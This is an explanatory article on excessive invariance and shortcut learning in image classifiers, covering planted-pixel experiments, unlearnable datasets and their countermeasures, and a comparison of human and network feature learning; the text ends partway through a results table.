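# Excessive invariance in machine learning models: when classifiers ignore the features humans rely on

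## What excessive invariance means

Excessive invariance is a fault in which a machine learning model's output stays the same even though its input has changed in a way that changes the correct answer. Researchers have studied it mostly in image classifiers, including some that score very well on ordinary tests. The term has since spread to other kinds of model. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025), for instance, applies it to networks that process graphs, which are data made up of nodes and the links between them.

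### Classifiers, features and tests

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "lorry". Most modern image classifiers are neural networks, which are chains of layers. Each layer uses adjustable weights to turn one list of numbers, called activations, into another. The last layer produces the logits, one score per class, and the classifier returns the class with the highest score. To train the network, engineers collect inputs paired with their correct labels, and an algorithm adjusts the weights step by step to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the outputs fit the labels. The standard loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, penalises assigning low probability to the correct label.

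A feature is any property of the input on which a decision could depend, such as the outline of an animal, the texture of its fur or the brightness of one pixel. A feature is diagnostic in a dataset if it predicts the label there, sometimes for accidental reasons. Cows are mostly photographed on grass, so a green background predicts "cow". The review *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes networks that fail to recognise a cow on a beach. A diagnostic feature doesn't have to be visible. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) deals mainly with traces of JPEG compression, which viewers can barely perceive.

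Engineers check whether a classifier has learned anything useful by testing it on inputs not used in training. In a same-distribution test, they hold out a random part of the collected data, so the test inputs share all the regularities of the training inputs, including accidental ones. In a shifted test, they change or remove some regularity, for example by showing cows on sand when the training images showed them on grass.

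Geirhos and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: go by shape, count the white pixels (the moons are smaller), or go by location. The network learned to go by location, so it did very well on new pictures with the same layout but guessed at random once location no longer indicated the class. The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, a popular account by three of the same researchers, points out that location and shape were equally valid solutions under the training conditions, so there was no reason to expect the network to prefer shape. The network could use location because it was fully connected, with separate weights for every position in the picture. A convolutional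 network, which applies the same filters everywhere, could not have done so.

The review sorts decision rules by how many of these hurdles they clear. Most conceivable rules do not even fit the training data. For example, "answer star if the picture contains a white pixel" fails because pictures of moons contain white pixels too. Overfitted rules rely on peculiarities found only in the training pictures, so they fit those pictures but fail a same-distribution test. A shortcut passes the same-distribution test but fails the shifted one, while the intended solution passes both. Geirhos and colleagues concede that what counts as intended is "in the eye of the beholder", though people usually have firm expectations.

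### When invariance helps and when it harms

A model is invariant to a change in its input if its output stays the same. Its makers often want this. A cat that has moved to the left of the picture is still a cat, and Geirhos and colleagues give such a shift as an example of what a model should ignore.

Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022), in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, compared 150 classifiers for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Models that were more invariant to rotation and loss of colour were also more accurate, with linear correlations above 0.8 for both kinds of change. To measure invariance, the researchers rotated each test image by 90, 180 and 270 degrees, or removed its colour. An image scored zero if the predicted class changed; otherwise it scored the geometric mean of the model's confidence before and after.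 The score does not use the correct labels, so a classifier that answered "cat" to every image with full confidence would get the highest possible score. The correlation was found for models that had already learned something, and for changes that seldom alter what a photograph shows.

Even a helpful invariance can reduce accuracy on some classes. Training on randomly cropped and rescaled copies of each image is a common way to make a network insensitive to position and size. According to *Grounding inductive biases in natural images* (2021), this lowered accuracy on about 12% of ImageNet classes compared with training on fixed central crops. Accuracy on cassette players fell by 22 percentage points on average, and it fell in all 25 comparisons. The researchers saw no pattern in the affected classes, so the reason for the drops remains an open question.

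Invariance becomes undesirable when a model ignores evidence that the answer depends on. The review's strongest statement on this is that some decision rules depend on a single predictive pixel alone, and that modern models can be invariant to almost all the features people would use to classify an image. The single pixel comes from experiments in which researchers planted it. The wider claim is that such invariance can happen, and the review gives no estimate of how often it does. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) is the source of that claim and of most of the exact vocabulary.

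### Oracle, semantic change and pre-image

Jacobsen and colleagues use the term "oracle" for the standard that determines an input's correct label, which in practice is usually human judgement. A change to the input is semantic if it alters the oracle's label and a nuisance change if it doesn't. The same operation can be either, depending on the input. Turning an image upside down is a nuisance change for a photograph of a cat but a semantic change for a handwritten 6, which then reads as a 9.

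Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, let the oracle also answer "none of these" for inputs that nobody could label. If someone scrambles a 3 into noise and the model still answers 3, that does not count as excessive invariance under their definition, because the altered image has to show some other digit.

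The pre-image of an input is the set of all inputs that the model treats in the same way, and "in the same way" can have a stricter or a looser meaning:

- The layer pre-image contains every input that produces the same activations at a chosen layer.
- The logit pre-image contains every input that produces the same logits.
- The decision pre-image contains every input that receives the same label.

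Each of these sets lies inside the next. In a chain of layers, each layer receives only the previous layer's output, so two inputs that agree at some layer also have equal logits, and equal logits give equal labels. The reverse does not hold. For example, logits of (2.0, 0.5) and (5.0, 1.0) differ but both give the first class. A pre-image can have more than one member because layers discard information. ReLU, a very common operation, sets every negative number to zero, so −1 and −3 become indistinguishable.

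A large pre-image is not a fault in itself, since a classifier with ten labels has to assign a vast number of images to each. It becomes a problem when the pre-image of an input contains another input that the oracle labels differently. An input deliberately altered to cause this is called an invariance-based adversarial example.

Excessive invariance is easy to find if it only requires a model to give the same label to two inputs whose correct labels differ. At least one of the model's answers must then be wrong, so any ordinary mistake provides an example. Tramèr and colleagues describe a trivial attack that pairs an 8 the model classifies correctly with any digit it mistakes for an 8. A finding of excessive invariance therefore has to meet a stricter condition to be interesting. Jacobsen and colleagues look for matching logits, which are much harder to get by accident. Tramèr and colleagues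 compare only the predicted labels but limit how far apart the two inputs may be.

### The opposite failure

Excessive sensitivity, the better known of the two failures, occurs when a classifier's output changes although the correct answer does not. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) cut pairs of crops from the same photograph, one pixel apart, as if the camera had turned very slightly. They tested two large networks, open-CLIP and DINOv2, by finding which of 1,300 other images of the same class was closest to each crop in the network's internal representation. With the worst one-pixel shift, the nearest image changed for about 40% of the test images. The predicted label changed less often, for about 15% of images with open-CLIP and 7% with DINOv2.

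Sensitivity and invariance are both relations between two inputs, and Jacobsen and colleagues show that a single error can count as either, depending on which input is used for comparison. Suppose people read an altered image as a 3 and the model reads it as an 8. Comparing the image with an ordinary 3 that the model gets right makes the model look too sensitive, because its output changes while the correct label stays the same. Comparing it with an ordinary 8 makes the model look too invariant, because the correct label changes but the output doesn't.

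A test can overstate how good a model is if it checks only whether the model ignores changes that don't matter, or only whether it notices changes that do. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) measures both for models that score how well a caption fits a picture. The first measure is the average change in score when the caption is paraphrased, where lower is better. The second is how often the original caption scores higher than a version with the wrong object, colour or number. A model that gave every caption the same score would be perfect on the first measure but unable to tell a correct caption from a wrong one.

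### An example with two features

The simplest example of excessive invariance has inputs of two numbers. Half the training inputs are (1, 1) and half are (−1, −1), so the two numbers always match. People label an input by the sign of the second number, but the classifier uses only the sign of the first.

| Input | Correct label | Classifier's answer | Occurs in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | plus | plus | yes |
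| (−1, −1) | minus | minus | yes |
| (1, −1) | minus | plus | no |
| (−1, 1) | plus | minus | no |

The classifier is 100% accurate on the training data and on any test set from the same distribution, because both contain only the first two rows. If we shuffle the first number across inputs at random, all four rows become equally common. The classifier is right on only two of them, so its accuracy falls to 50%, the same as random guessing.

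The classifier gives the same output for every point whose first coordinate is 1. Moving from (1, 1) to (1, −1) changes the correct label but not the output, so the classifier is excessively invariant. It is also excessively sensitive, because moving from (1, 1) to (−1, 1) flips the output even though the correct label stays the same.

Suppose the first layer passes both input numbers on unchanged, and the two logits are the first number and its negative. For the input (1, 1), the pre-image at the first layer is that single point, the logit pre-image is the vertical line through it, and the decision pre-image is the half-plane where the first number is positive. The network keeps the second number through the first layer and discards it only when computing the logits.

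A classifier that used the second number would have exactly the same training accuracy, and more data of the same kind could not distinguish the two classifiers. Accuracy is an average over the test inputs, weighted by how often each occurs, so it doesn't measure how a model behaves on inputs unlike those in the test, such as (1, −1). Whether invariance is excessive always depends on the oracle that sets the correct labels. If people had labelled by the first number instead, the classifier that uses it would have been correct on every input.

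Jacobsen and colleagues tested a similar but less artificial case. The task was to tell whether a point lay on the smaller or larger of two spheres with the same centre, in a space of many dimensions. The correct rule uses all of a point's coordinates to measure its distance from the centre. They built a classifier that ignored the last coordinate. One coordinate among many usually adds little to the distance, so the classifier still reached perfect accuracy on the test points. Yet changing only that coordinate can move every point on the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the classifier's output, and accuracy dropped to chance when points were shifted this way. Because the researchers built this flaw in by hand, the result shows that a highly accurate classifier can ignore a feature that matters, but leaves open whether training produces such classifiers. On that question, they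 cite earlier work on the same task by Gilmer and colleagues, in which trained networks ignored up to 60% of the meaningful input dimensions and remained almost perfectly accurate.

### Shortcuts and what they leave out

"Shortcut" and "excessive invariance" often describe the same decision rule. "Shortcut" refers to what the model uses, here the first number, and "excessive invariance" to what it ignores, here the second. Geirhos and colleagues write that using certain features "creates insensitivity towards other features".

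Excessive invariance and shortcut learning can occur separately, though. A classifier that answers "star" to every picture is as invariant as possible, but by the review's definition it has taken no shortcut, because it already fails on the training data. A model can also rely on a shortcut and still respond to other features. If the classifier in the example computed the first number plus half the second, (1, 1) would score 1.5 and (1, −1) would score 0.5. The score changes but stays positive, so the model is invariant in its decision but not in its logits.

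Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, observe that the field still has no agreed formal definition of a shortcut. Some researchers, like the review, use the term for a feature that works on same-distribution data but fails under a shift. Others use it for a feature whose link with the label is not causal, or one that small adversarial perturbations can disrupt. Li and colleagues propose a measure based on pairs of inputs on which two features conflict. In the two-number example, pairs that differ in the first number but share the second have the same correct label, so the rate at which the classifier gives them different answers measures excessive sensitivity. Pairs that share the first number but differ in the second have different correct labels, so the rate at which the classifier gives them the same answer measures excessive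 invariance. The "shortcut bias" is the average of the two rates. For the classifier above, both rates are 1, so the bias is also 1, the highest possible value. The bias could not be computed from the training data alone, because they contain no pairs of either kind.

The definition is broad. Li and colleagues prove that if some feature completely determines the correct label, then any classifier that is right sometimes but not always has a shortcut relative to that feature. Even a classifier that always answers "star" would have one.

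A network's use of the wrong feature and its loss of the right one seem to be partly separate processes. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) trained image classifiers on clean data and on data with a built-in cue, such as a background that matched the species of bird. They then trained some blocks of layers on one kind of data and the remaining blocks on the other, tested the results on clean images, and calculated how much each block added to the error. Early layers added to it mostly by encoding the misleading feature, and deep layers mostly by losing features that predict the label on clean data. No single block accounted for the whole effect, and the pattern varied considerably between datasets and network designs.

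## One informative pixel in CIFAR-10 photographs

Malhotra, Evans and Bowers (2020), in *Hiding a plane with a pixel*, ran a test much like the two-number example, but with real photographs. Every training picture showed an object, such as an aeroplane or a horse, and contained one pixel whose position and colour depended on the object's category. Either the object or the pixel was enough to predict the training labels. The networks learned to rely on the pixel and made little or no use of the object.

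The three researchers, psychologists at the University of Bristol, wanted to know how closely convolutional networks resemble human vision. People recognise objects mainly by shape, even when colour or texture would also work. Some earlier studies had found that convolutional networks favour shape too, but those networks might have learned this from data in which shape was the best predictor. Malhotra and colleagues asked whether the networks have an "innate" shape bias, meaning that they rely on shape even when another feature predicts the category equally well. The networks might have such a bias because each layer combines small local features into larger ones, which suits shapes better than colours.

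### Planting the pixel

The researchers started with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, with 6,000 images in each. They enlarged every image from 32 by 32 pixels to 224 by 224 (50,176 pixels) and replaced one pixel in each. They set an average position and colour for that pixel in each category, then drew the actual values for each image from bell curves (Gaussian distributions) around those averages, so the pixel varied a little between images in the same category.

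They trained two well-known convolutional networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-101. The main results come from networks pretrained on ImageNet, which could already recognise photographed objects before they were trained on images with a planted pixel. The results were qualitatively the same for networks trained from scratch and for several different training algorithms.

Malhotra and colleagues then measured accuracy on new images under three conditions:

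- **Same:** each test image has a pixel typical of its own category, as in training.
- **Diff:** the pixels are swapped between categories, so a dog might have the pixel that went with cats in training.
- **NoPix:** the test images have no added pixel.

Same is a same-distribution test, and the other two are shifted tests. With ten equally common categories, guessing gives 10% accuracy. The networks reached about 90% when trained and tested on unaltered photographs, so we can work out roughly what each decision rule would score:

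| Decision rule | Same | Diff | NoPix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go by the photograph and ignore the pixel | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Go by the pixel and ignore the photograph | 100% | 0% | 10% |
| Go by the pixel if there is one, otherwise by the photograph | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| Guess | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A score below 10% in Diff is stronger evidence of reliance on the pixel than a score of exactly 10%. A network that had learned nothing would still score about 10% by chance. A lower score requires systematic errors, and the swapped pixel is the part of the image that points to a wrong answer. But Diff doesn't measure whether the network could still recognise the object without the pixel. NoPix measures this, and it separates the second and third rows of the table.

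### Results for the pixel and for two kinds of noise

Both networks were nearly perfect in Same. In Diff their accuracy was at or below chance, and in NoPix VGG-16 was close to chance, matching the predictions in the second row of the table. ResNet-101 did somewhat better in NoPix, so it may also have used other features of the photographs, but its accuracy was still far below its score in Same.

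*The contrasting roles of shape in human vision and convolutional neural networks* (Malhotra and Bowers, 2019), an earlier conference paper, helps to explain the difference between the networks. The researchers first added the same pixel to every image in a category, and both networks fell to 0% in Diff and to chance in NoPix. ResNet-101 recovered some accuracy in NoPix only when they let the pixel's position and colour vary. A less regular pixel seems to allow some learning of other features, at least in that network.

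These networks are excessively invariant. If we replace everything in a picture of a dog except the planted pixel with a picture of a cat, they still classify the image as a dog. They are also excessively sensitive, because changing only that pixel changes the classification.

Malhotra and colleagues regard the enlarged images as a hard test because the network has to find one useful pixel among 50,176 instead of 1,024. But enlarging a photograph sevenfold also makes it very smooth, which could make a single odd pixel easier to detect. They found much the same pattern when they trained VGG-16 from scratch on images of the original size, so the enlargement can't be the whole explanation.

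The researchers also converted the pictures to greyscale and tried two kinds of noise spread over the whole image. "Salt-and-pepper" noise turned randomly chosen pixels black or white. Different pixels were chosen for each image, so no single pixel was informative, but the probability of changing a pixel depended on the category and ranged from 3% to 6%. "Additive" noise made the images in each category lighter or darker and added a little grain. It shifted the brightness of every pixel by a random amount within 4 of the category's average shift, which lay between −50 and 50 on a scale of 0 to 255. With either kind, people find it difficult to tell one category's noise from another's.

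For both kinds of noise, the networks were again nearly perfect in the Same condition and near chance when the noise was absent. Salt-and-pepper noise also brought accuracy in the Diff condition down to chance or below. With additive noise, however, the networks did worse when there was no noise than when the noise came from the wrong category. Malhotra and colleagues infer that the networks needed some noise to make use of an image at all. This suggests some caution in reading the NoPix scores, because an image without noise is unlike anything in the training set, and unfamiliarity could explain part of the drop.

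Regularisation, meant to help a network do well on new data, did not change the overall pattern. The researchers tried dropout (switching off random units during training), weight decay (penalising large weights) and batch normalisation (rescaling activations). These methods may fail because they mainly discourage overfitted rules, whereas the pixel rule is a shortcut.

### Experience with unmarked photographs

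People who see an object under noise can draw on their past experience of objects. Malhotra and colleagues used VGG-16 and the single informative pixel to test whether networks would do the same.

In one experiment, only three randomly chosen categories had the pixel. The network's accuracy was nearly 90% on the seven unaltered categories and nearly 100% on the three marked ones, but on the marked ones it fell below chance when the pixel was removed. What the network learned about recognising objects in the seven unaltered categories did not carry over to the other three. Accuracy probably fell so low because, in this training set, the absence of the pixel was evidence for one of the seven unaltered categories.

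In another experiment, the researchers first trained the network on ordinary CIFAR-10 images until it reached about 90% accuracy, then continued training on the same images with a pixel added. Accuracy in Diff fell from about 90% to 0%. Accuracy in NoPix fell close to chance, so the network had also lost its ability to classify the unaltered photographs. This is "catastrophic forgetting", a well-known problem in which a network loses an old skill while learning a new one. Malhotra and colleagues mention elastic weight consolidation, a method designed to reduce such forgetting, but leave open whether it would help here.

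They also made the pixel less reliable by randomly leaving it out of some training images. When present, it had a fixed position and colour for each category. When 90% of the training images had the pixel, accuracy in NoPix was about 70%, compared with about 90% for a network trained on unaltered images. When 70% had it, accuracy was higher but still below normal. Weight decay lowered accuracy here, although it is supposed to lead to more general solutions.

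If 90% of images had the pixel, a network that used only the pixel, and guessed when it was missing, would be right on about 91% of images. This is about as accurate as using the photograph. If 70% had the pixel, the same rule would be right on only 73% of images, which is less accurate than using the photograph. The effect was strong enough that the pixel still reduced what the network learned about the photographs in this case.

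Part of this loss may also come from a shortage of useful training images. At the 90% level, only about 5,000 of the 50,000 training images lack the pixel, and the network may learn about objects mainly from those. Malhotra and colleagues did not train a network on the unmarked images alone, so we can't tell how much of the drop comes from this shortage.

### A first layer of fixed filters

The remedy that Malhotra and colleagues tried was to stop the network from learning its own first layer. They replaced the first layer of VGG-16 with Gabor filters, which training could not change. A Gabor filter responds to stripes or edges of a certain width and direction, and neuroscientists use such filters as a standard model of simple cells in the first visual area of the brain's cortex. Leaving aside the imaginary part of the researchers' formula, a filter's weight at position (x, y) is

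g(x, y) = exp(−(x′² + γ²y′²) / 2σ²) · cos(2πx′/λ + φ),

where x′ and y′ are the coordinates after rotation by the angle θ. The cosine produces stripes with a wavelength of λ pixels, and φ shifts them sideways. The exponential makes them fade out away from the centre, with σ setting how quickly and γ how elongated the filter is. The researchers combined eight directions, four shifts and two degrees of elongation, which gives 64 filters, the same number as in the layer they replaced. They tried wavelengths from 3 to 8 pixels and three bandwidths taken from measurements in macaque monkeys, and trained each version five times on greyscale images of the original size.

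Filters of this kind weaken details much finer than their stripes, such as an isolated pixel. With wavelengths of 4 or 5 pixels and above, accuracy was nearly the same in Same, Diff and NoPix for both the single pixel and salt-and-pepper noise, so the network no longer depended on either one. Additive noise still had some effect, probably because a change in overall brightness isn't a fine detail, but accuracy stayed well above chance in all three conditions. The filters' bandwidth made little difference to these results.

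Malhotra and colleagues report that the filters also lowered the network's accuracy on ordinary photographs, from around 95%, the standard result on unmodified CIFAR-10, to around 70%. Part of this drop may come from discarding colour and from using a single wavelength and bandwidth at a time, which they did to compare settings systematically. But they believe the filters also removed fine, unstructured details that ordinary networks use and people ignore. They see the drop as evidence that the usual solutions are fragile, not as a defect of the filters, though they accept that it is a problem from an engineer's point of view.

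They also say that the filters do not create a shape bias. If someone planted a predictive feature large enough to pass through the filters, the network would use it instead of the object's shape. The fixed layer removes one class of shortcuts by making them hard to detect, but it doesn't change how the rest of the network selects among the remaining features.

### One-Pixel Shortcut

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) also planted pixels, in *One-Pixel Shortcut*, to protect people's pictures from unauthorised use as training data. They wanted to alter images so slightly that people would hardly notice, yet make any network trained on them useless on normal images. Researchers call such data "unlearnable examples".

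Malhotra and colleagues had placed their pixels at random, whereas Wu and colleagues searched for the most effective ones. For each class, their algorithm considers every position in a 32 by 32 image and eight extreme colours, in which each of the red, green and blue channels is either off or at its maximum. That makes 8,192 candidates. For each candidate, it measures how far the colour already at that position is from the proposed colour in every image of the class, then computes

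score = average difference / variance of the difference.

The candidate pixel with the highest score is used for every image in the class. A high score means the new colour is far from the original, and by a similar amount in every image. For example, if the top corner of most aeroplane pictures were bright sky, a black pixel there would score well. The search needs no neural network and takes about 30 seconds for the whole dataset.

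Networks trained on the altered images reached almost 100% training accuracy within a few epochs (passes through the data), much faster than on normal images. On unaltered test images they did badly:

| Network | Trained on normal images | Trained on altered images |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 70.27% | 22.19% |
| ResNet-18 | 94.01% | 15.56% |
| DenseNet-121 | 94.10% | 11.45% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 96.08% | 12.76% |
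| CVT-7-4 (vision transformer) | 87.46% | 18.21% |
| CCT-7-3×1 (vision transformer) | 88.98% | 17.95% |

The effect also appears in vision transformers, which work quite differently from purely convolutional networks, so it isn't limited to one type of design. Accuracy stayed between about 15% and 22% for WideResNets ranging from 0.37 million to 146 million weights, with no clear trend as size increased. On the first 100 classes of ImageNet, the accuracy of three networks fell from between 64% and 76% to between 9% and 12%. Chance is 1% with 100 classes, so these networks must still have used something in the photographs.

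Wu and colleagues also ran a test similar to Diff. They took the change made to one image, applied it to another, and counted an answer as correct if it matched the class from which the change came. A ResNet-18 trained on the altered images was correct 72.43% of the time, compared with 9.82% for one trained on normal images. The first figure might have been higher if every moved pixel had ended up the right colour, but the researchers transferred the difference from the original colour, so the pixel's final colour depended on the colour already in the new image.

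The choice of pixel mattered. With a random position and colour for each class, accuracy on normal images averaged 50.67% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 11.29 points. Accuracy was 46.22% when the pixel had a carefully chosen position but a random colour in each image, and 85.34% when it had a class colour but no fixed position. So position was a much stronger cue than colour, and the two together were stronger still.

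The result for random pixels doesn't fit easily with the near-chance NoPix scores that Malhotra and Bowers got, also with randomly placed pixels. One difference is that Wu and colleagues randomly cropped and flipped the training images in all their standard training. This moves the planted pixel and sometimes cuts it off, which weakens the link between its position and the class. Nobody seems to have tested whether this explains the gap.

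### What weakens or removes the effect

Wu and colleagues state that adversarial training and strong augmentation cannot erase the effect of their pixel. Their own results support this for the usual form of adversarial training, but much less well for augmentation. They compared their method with an earlier one, error-minimising noise, which adds faint noise to the whole image. They also combined the two in a dataset called CIFAR-10-S. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-18 on normal test images:

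| Training method | Normal images | One pixel | Error-minimising noise | Both (CIFAR-10-S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.01% | 15.56% | 19.58% | 16.67% |
| Mixup | 94.75% | 33.13% | 38.18% | 23.23% |
| Cutout | 94.77% | 61.68% | 25.83% | 24.38% |
| RandAugment | 94.91% | 71.18% | 51.66% | 39.62% |
| RandAugment and Cutout | 94.86% | 79.70% | 36.26% | 33.85% |
| Adversarial training | 82.72% | 11.08% | 83.02% | 10.61% |

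Mixup blends pairs of training images, Cutout blanks out a random square in each image, and RandAugment applies random distortions. Cutout sometimes covers the planted pixel, so the network has to learn other features from those images. Cutout and RandAugment together brought accuracy back to almost 80%. Planting more pixels made the effect harder to undo. With RandAugment alone, accuracy was 71.18% for one planted pixel but 46.45% for two.

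Adversarial training had the opposite pattern. It completely removed the effect of the error-minimising noise, with 83.02% accuracy, but left the network at 11.08% with the single pixel and 10.61% with both changes combined. This is because the usual form of adversarial training changes each colour value by at most 8/255, or about 3% of its range, which is enough to mask faint noise but not a pixel set to an extreme colour.

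Wu and colleagues also tried adversarial training with a limit on the total size of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all colour values), which allowed the whole change to fall on one pixel. Accuracy rose to 43.26% with a limit of 0.5, 50.29% with a limit of 1, and 73.70% with a limit of 2. A limit of 2 is large enough to overwrite any single pixel, because each of a pixel's three colour values can change by at most 1, which makes the largest possible change √3, or about 1.73. At that limit the planted pixel no longer had an effect, but a network trained in the same way on normal images also reached only 73.45%.

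*Image Shortcut Squeezing* (2023) later treated the pixel as an extreme case of fine detail, much as Malhotra and colleagues did with their Gabor filters. A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, which removes a single odd pixel but mostly preserves larger structures. The paper reports 85.16% accuracy after median filtering and 82.53% after JPEG compression. Both methods reduced accuracy far less than the fixed Gabor layer did, although the networks and training procedures were different.

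In 2023, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, showed how to find the planted pixel without knowing anything about the original images. They first trained a linear classifier, which multiplies each colour value by a weight and adds up the results, with a separate set of weights for each class. When they displayed the weights as pictures, the planted pixels stood out. They then removed from every image the part that these weights could detect. If the columns of a matrix Q are perpendicular vectors of length one that span the ten sets of weights, the cleaned image is

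x − QQᵀx,

where x is the original image written as a list of 3,072 numbers. This removes at most ten of the 3,072 dimensions. A ResNet-18 trained on the cleaned images reached 87.94% accuracy, up from 15.35% without cleaning. The same procedure on normal images gave 90.16%, so little of the pixel's effect was left. It worked much less well on the combination of pixel and error-minimising noise, where accuracy rose only to 39.43%.

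Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also tested how much a network trained with the pixel had learned about the photographs. They kept all its layers except the last, and trained a new last layer on 5,000 normal images. The best accuracy was 47.70%. The same procedure gave 35.97% with an untrained, randomly initialized network, so training on the altered images had added about 12 percentage points. The gain was about 4 points for VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, and 19 points for a vision transformer. The networks' inner layers therefore held some information about the object, even though the networks ignored it almost entirely in their decisions.

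### What a planted pixel can show

The main objection to all these experiments is that the researchers added the pixel. Ordinary photographs of horses don't have a pixel of a particular colour near a particular spot, so a network trained on them might well learn to recognise horses. Malhotra and Bowers raised this objection themselves and replied that popular datasets are known to contain biases from the way people collected them, so similar features "may well be present" in those too. This suspicion is reasonable, but confirming it requires examining networks trained on unmodified data.

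As indirect support, Malhotra and Bowers cite Su, Vargas and Kouichi, who trained networks on normal images and then searched for a single pixel that would make the network misclassify a given picture. The search succeeded on 68% of CIFAR-10 images and 41% of ImageNet images. Malhotra and Bowers suggest that the networks had learned chance links between pixel values and categories. But the attack only demonstrates excessive sensitivity. An unusual pixel can make a network misclassify a picture even if the network hasn't learned to associate that pixel with any category, and the network may be using the rest of the picture as well.

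The planted pixel is better suited to studying a narrower question, what a network learns when any one of several features would be enough. This is hard to study with ordinary data because nobody knows exactly which features are available or how well each one predicts the label. The researchers controlled both here. The objects also remained recognisable, since a ResNet-18 that Wu and colleagues had trained on normal images classified the altered training images with 99.52% accuracy. The network trained on the altered images could therefore have learned the same rule, but it didn't.

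Even so, the experiments can't isolate the role of shape. A CIFAR-10 photograph also contains colours, textures and backgrounds that help to identify the object, and a network that performs at chance in NoPix is ignoring all of them. As Malhotra and colleagues argue, the results rule out a strong built-in preference for shape, but they don't show whether a network would rely more on shape or texture. The researchers also expect convolutional networks would use shape if it were the most diagnostic feature. These experiments tested networks, so they can't show whether people would ignore such a pixel.

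Networks come to rely on the pixel, but the reason is less certain. Malhotra and colleagues think that training selects features by their predictive power, which fits their finding that networks relied more on the rest of the image when fewer images had the pixel. Wu and colleagues emphasise how easy the pixel is to learn. They measured how far the weights of ResNet-18 had moved from their starting values when training accuracy first reached 90%, and the distance was much smaller with the planted pixel than with normal images. Gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, tends to find solutions near its starting point, so it would reach the pixel rule first. Once the network fits nearly all the training images, there is little error left to drive it to learn other features. This account does not by itself explain why, in both groups' experiments, networks that could already recognise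 the objects lost that ability after further training.

One proposal is that a feature is easy if a linear classifier can use it. *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (2021) shows that adding such features is enough to make a dataset unlearnable, even when they are too faint to see. A planted pixel fits this description well. When Sandoval-Segura and colleagues gave a linear classifier only the changes made by Wu and colleagues' method, without the photographs, it identified the class 99.93% of the time. But they also found an exception, a method whose added patterns a linear classifier could sort with only 39.58% accuracy. A ResNet-18 trained on those images still scored just 13.77% on normal ones. A small two-layer convolutional network can tell the patterns apart, so they may still count as simple in a looser sense.

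## People given the same choice of features

The pixel experiments left open whether people would also have learned to use the pixel. In *Feature blindness*, Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022) gave people and networks comparable tasks, in which they had to learn new categories that could be recognised either by shape or by another feature. People mostly learned the shape and ignored the other feature, even when it was clearly visible and predicted the category better. Networks mostly learned the other feature and ignored the shape.

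The researchers wanted to know where the human preference for shape comes from. If people learned it from experience, as networks can, they should shift to another feature when a new task rewards it. If the preference reflects a limit on what people can learn, it should persist.

### Figures made of coloured patches

Each picture showed 30 to 55 coloured patches on a white background, arranged in five straight segments. The layout of the segments gave the figure its shape, and each of the five categories had its own shape. Each experiment paired shape with one of four other features:

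- **Patch location:** one patch of a particular colour always appeared at a particular place in the picture.
- **Segment colour:** one of the five segments always had a colour found only in that category.
- **Patch size:** the average size of the patches depended on the category.
- **Overall colour:** all patches in a picture had the same colour, which depended on the category.

Other details varied at random, and the whole figure could appear anywhere in the picture and in any of four orientations.

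Each experiment had two versions. In the "equal" version, both features predicted the category in every training picture. In the "unequal" version, the non-shape feature still did, but the segments were scattered at random in 20% of the training pictures, so these had no consistent shape. Someone who went by shape and guessed on the scattered pictures could be right on at most about 84% of the training pictures (80% plus a fifth of the other 20%), while someone who used the non-shape feature could be right on all of them.

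Twenty-five people took part online in each of the eight versions. They saw 300 training pictures for one second each, chose a category for each one and then received feedback. In a pilot study, the researchers highlighted a patch in one picture and asked people to click on the patch at the same position in another. The median click was a quarter of a patch's width from the centre of the correct patch, so people could see and remember even the smallest feature.

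The main network was ResNet-50, already trained on ImageNet. The researchers trained it further on 2,000 of the new pictures until its loss stopped falling, and averaged the results over ten runs.

### Tests that separate the features

After every 60 training pictures, people saw 40 new pictures without feedback, ten in each of four conditions:

- **Both:** shape and the non-shape feature indicate the same category, as in training.
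- **Conflict:** the shape comes from one category and the non-shape feature from another.
- **Shape:** only the shape indicates a category.
- **Non-shape:** the segments are scattered, so only the non-shape feature indicates a category.

In Conflict, an answer counted as correct if it matched the shape. Guessing gives 20% accuracy in every condition, and each way of solving the task leads to a different pattern:

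| What the learner uses | Both | Conflict | Shape | Non-shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | high | high | high | low |
| Non-shape feature only | high | low | low | high |
| Both features | high | medium | high | high |
| Neither | low | low | low | low |

For comparison, Malhotra and colleagues calculated how an ideal learner with no preference for any feature would answer. This learner counts how often each feature value occurs in each category and combines the counts by Bayes' rule:

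P(category | picture) ∝ P(category) × P(value of feature 1 | category) × P(value of feature 2 | category) × …

It estimates each of the conditional probabilities as

(times the value occurred in the category + 1) / (pictures seen from the category + number of possible values).

The equal version with overall colour has five shapes and five colours. After 300 pictures, the ideal learner has seen about 60 from each category. It gives a category's own shape a probability of 61/65 and each other shape 1/65, and it does the same for colours. In Conflict, the category that matches the shape and the one that matches the colour each score 61/65 × 1/65, while the other three each score 1/65 × 1/65. Because the ideal learner uses both features, it gives the shape's category and the colour's category the same probability, 61/125, or about 49%.

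### What people and networks learned

The table summarises the results for people and for ResNet-50. "High" and "low" are relative to the 20% expected from guessing.

| Learner and task | Both | Conflict | Shape | Non-shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
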